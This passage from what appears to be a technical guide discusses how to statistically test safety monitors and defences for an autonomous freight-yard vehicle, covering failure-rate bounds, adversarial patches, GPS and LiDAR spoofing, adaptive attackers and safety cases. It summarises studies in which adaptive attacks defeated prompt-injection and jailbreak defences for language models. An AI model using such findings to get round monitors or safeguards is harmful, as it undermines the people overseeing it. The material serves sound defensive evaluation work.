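p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%,

which is the ceiling that Yang and Wang report. It is the upper end of a two-sided interval. A one-sided 95% limit uses 0.05 instead and gives 3.0%. Both are correct, but anyone comparing two monitors should check that their figures use the same method. Neither figure says much about a full day's driving. If each scene lasted a minute, 3.6% would mean about two false alarms an hour.

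Both missed failures occurred because the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor's rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians. FAME would miss that mistake every time. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. To apply it during driving, the monitor would need another way to identify real pedestrians.

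### When every run passes

If a system passes n runs without a failure, the one-sided 95% limit on its failure rate comes from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p,

p ≈ 3 / n.

The scenario card asks for 30 runs. By the statistical rule of three, a vehicle that passes them all could still fail up to about 10% of the time under the same conditions. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, and 0.1% takes 3,000.

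The rule also applies to time. To show that the yard vehicle raises a false alarm less than once in 20 days, testers need about 60 days of ordinary driving without a false alarm. A monitor that just met the target would have a 5% chance of passing, so the test is worth attempting only if the real rate is well below the target.

The runs must also be independent. A simulation that gives exactly the same result each time provides one run's worth of evidence, even if testers repeat it 30 times. Testers also have to report every set of runs. A vehicle that really fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs in a set. If the team makes a small, useless change after each failed set and tests again, the chance that at least one of ten sets passes is about 35%.

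Very low failure rates are out of reach by this method. Some equipment on civil aircraft must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is a reasonable requirement, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They then ask what a failure-free test of t₀ hours should tell someone with no earlier opinion of the software. In their model, the probability that it survives another t hours is

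t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the yard vehicle would have an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. Even odds of surviving another 10⁹ hours would require a failure-free test of the same length, about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can raise the odds, but most of the confidence comes from that knowledge. To reach a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an assessor essentially has to believe in that figure before the test begins.

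Faster computers now allow much longer tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the software that decides whether a run has passed. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

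### Why these limits do not cover an attacker

Every calculation above assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the conditions in which the system will work, but an attacker chooses those conditions.

Suppose testers run 300 spoofing attacks on the yard vehicle, with drifts chosen at random between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, and it passes every time. The rule of three gives a failure rate below 1%. But the vehicle in the fallback tests cannot stop in time when the drift is 0.5 m/s, so an attacker who uses that drift succeeds every time. Even if testers widen the range, when only 1% of the possible attacks are dangerous, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing them all, and an attacker needs to find only one. Similarly, Al-Eryani shows that one falsified measurement too many can take a monitor from certain detection to no detection.

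A patch defence can perform much worse against some patches than its average score suggests. Zheng and colleagues scored how well one detector, RetinaNet, found people when different defences protected it from a range of patches. The LGS defence averaged 75.8 and PAD averaged 81.3. Against their respective worst patches, LGS fell to 42.9 and PAD only to 79.4. However, PAD takes 30 s per image.

This makes a reproducible failure stronger evidence than a pass. If testers can reproduce a failure, the weakness exists under those test conditions, however many other tests the safeguard passes. They still have to find out whether an attacker could create the same conditions outside the test. A long list of passes shows only that the safeguard handled those attacks at that strength. A single combined rate would hide this difference, as in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign tests.

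### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a safeguard works and changes the attack to get round it. Image recognition researchers learned to test for this after defences that had looked strong at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks (e.g. Tramèr et al., 2020).

Language-model researchers then repeated the mistake, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Nasr's team re-tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adapted ones. The team used automated search and a contest with over 500 people, and the contestants succeeded in every scenario they tried.

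Other re-evaluations had similar results. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that all eight defences it examined failed. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences against harmful requests to a language model. They reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 98% to 97.9% and 93.4%, and that of a weaker attack from 50% to 39.9% and 35.2%.

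These percentages do not apply to a satellite monitor or a laser scanner, but the same reasoning does. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) argues that filters that delete isolated laser points can stop crude LiDAR spoofing, but not an attacker who arranges false points to look like a real object.

Testers therefore need a team whose job is to defeat the safeguard. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. It measures successful attacks together with the useful work the system still completes, the number of approvals it requests from people, and the extra computing time. For the yard vehicle, the results should be separate for each level of knowledge:

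| Attacker | What the test team receives | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A view of the vehicle from the fence | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Owner of an identical vehicle | Unlimited trials on that vehicle, but no documents | Number of trials before the first success |
| Insider | Design documents, settings and the monitor's threshold | Largest harm without an alarm |

Urbina and colleagues used the last measure. Limits on the team's time and number of attempts should also be agreed beforehand and stated in the report, because no success in two days is a very different result from no success in six months.

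### How much real attackers know

Many engineers object that hardly anyone outside a laboratory knows this much, and some evidence supports them. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed people who work with AI and found that researchers often assume attackers have too much access to models and training data and can make an impractical number of trial queries. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), another survey, found that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also describes a gap between the threats researchers study and those practitioners face.

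Attackers face further obstacles in physical systems. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that an attacker who understands how two measurements relate can often defeat a check that compares them, but may have to compromise several sensors at once. Each failed attempt in the yard could also stop the vehicle and alert the operator, whereas failed attempts on a website may have no consequences.

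The objection is weaker for edge devices than for software on a company's own servers, because an attacker can buy the same drone or vehicle, open it and practise in private. According to the 2023 survey, real systems may also have more points of attack than researchers consider. Incident counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

Expertise is also becoming easier to obtain. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 image-recognition defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real-world code. Models have improved greatly since then, so the real-world figure is a poor guide to what an unskilled attacker could do now.

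The attacker that designers test against should depend on the harm an attack could cause. If a successful attack could kill someone, designers should assume the attacker knows the threshold, because they can't replace every vehicle after it leaks. If an attack would only cause a needless stop, the success rate of an outsider who doesn't know the threshold is more useful for deciding what to fix first.

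### When results expire

A test result applies only to the version of the system and the kind of conditions tested. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that rejects pictures in which a detector is likely to miss people. They set its threshold to reject 5% of the safe pictures among ordinary photographs. In the pictures it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. That share fell to an average of 34.2% when they used the same threshold on six new kinds of picture.

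That average includes cartoons and tattoos, which are unlikely to matter in a freight yard. The detector still found 71.4% of people in pictures with rain, snow or fog. This drop is smaller, but large enough that a summer test would not be sufficient for winter.

| Change | What to rerun on the yard vehicle |
|---|---|
| New vision model or planner | Patterns, signs and written instructions; detection delay under full load |
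| New firmware | Signature and settings checks, every fallback, detection delay |
| New or replaced sensor | False-alarm count, the spoofing grid, cross-checks with other sensors |
| New site | Free space, stopping places, reflections, local surfaces and signs |
| New monitor threshold | False alarms and all tests that rely on that monitor |
| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the vehicle's safeguards |

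The last row applies even if nobody has touched the vehicle, as the adapted LiDAR removal attack showed.

Repairs raise the same problem. If the vehicle fails on run 200 and engineers correct the fault, the 199 earlier passes may not be valid evidence for the new version. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it could make the software. For a safety-critical function, engineers should restart the count unless they can show that the change could not have affected that function.

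### Test results in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results are one part of that evidence, and proofs, design reviews and field data can cover some of what tests miss.

A proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proved rule that untrusted text can never authorise an action, and a filter whose strength the researchers could measure but not prove. The filter blocked 94% of fixed attacks and did somewhat worse against adaptive ones. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action succeeded. That result alone is weak evidence, because even if the attempts were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 22%. Confidence in the rule comes from the proof, and the 12 attempts check whether the real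 software matches it.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ. In 2011, they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

Design review can find problems that no test run triggered. For example, an engineer can trace the yard vehicle's brake wiring to see whether the stop command passes through the AI's computer. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether the same attack could reach both the AI and its monitor, for example because they use the same family of model. Field data gives the best count of false alarms but is poor evidence about attacks, because a year without a detected attack could mean that there were no attacks or that the monitor missed them.

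Engineers often combine these sources informally, which can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. If a company's last ten products all met their safety targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one will too at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. That record and a long failure-free test support each other, but not nearly enough to establish a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours.

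*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes systems whose structure lets an assessor calculate confidence with simple arithmetic. In one such design, a complex controller works alongside a protection system simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor sees a 1 in 100 chance that the protection system has a fault, the chance of both failing on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. If an attacker can make the controller fail at will, that upper limit rises to 1 in 100. Safety cases therefore need separate calculations for accidents and attacks.

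Yang and Wang propose a similar role for FAME under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The monitor and a verified safe state would help meet the safety requirement that the neural network cannot meet alone. This argument depends on the monitor's rules being complete, but the two mislabelled pedestrians show that they were not.

If the yard vehicle passes its scenario card, the entry in its safety case could look like this:

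| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the satellite position drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, the vehicle stops within 1.5 m of its path |
| Test evidence | 30 passes in 30 runs; failure rate under these conditions below 10% with 95% confidence |
| Attacker | Knew the route but not the monitor's threshold |
| Conditions | Straight path, 3 m/s, dry surface, false position introduced after the receiver |
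| Other evidence | Design review confirms that braking does not use the satellite position |
| Open items | Faster drifts, wet ground, an attacker who knows the threshold |
| Rerun after | Any change to the software, position sensors, brakes, monitor settings or site |
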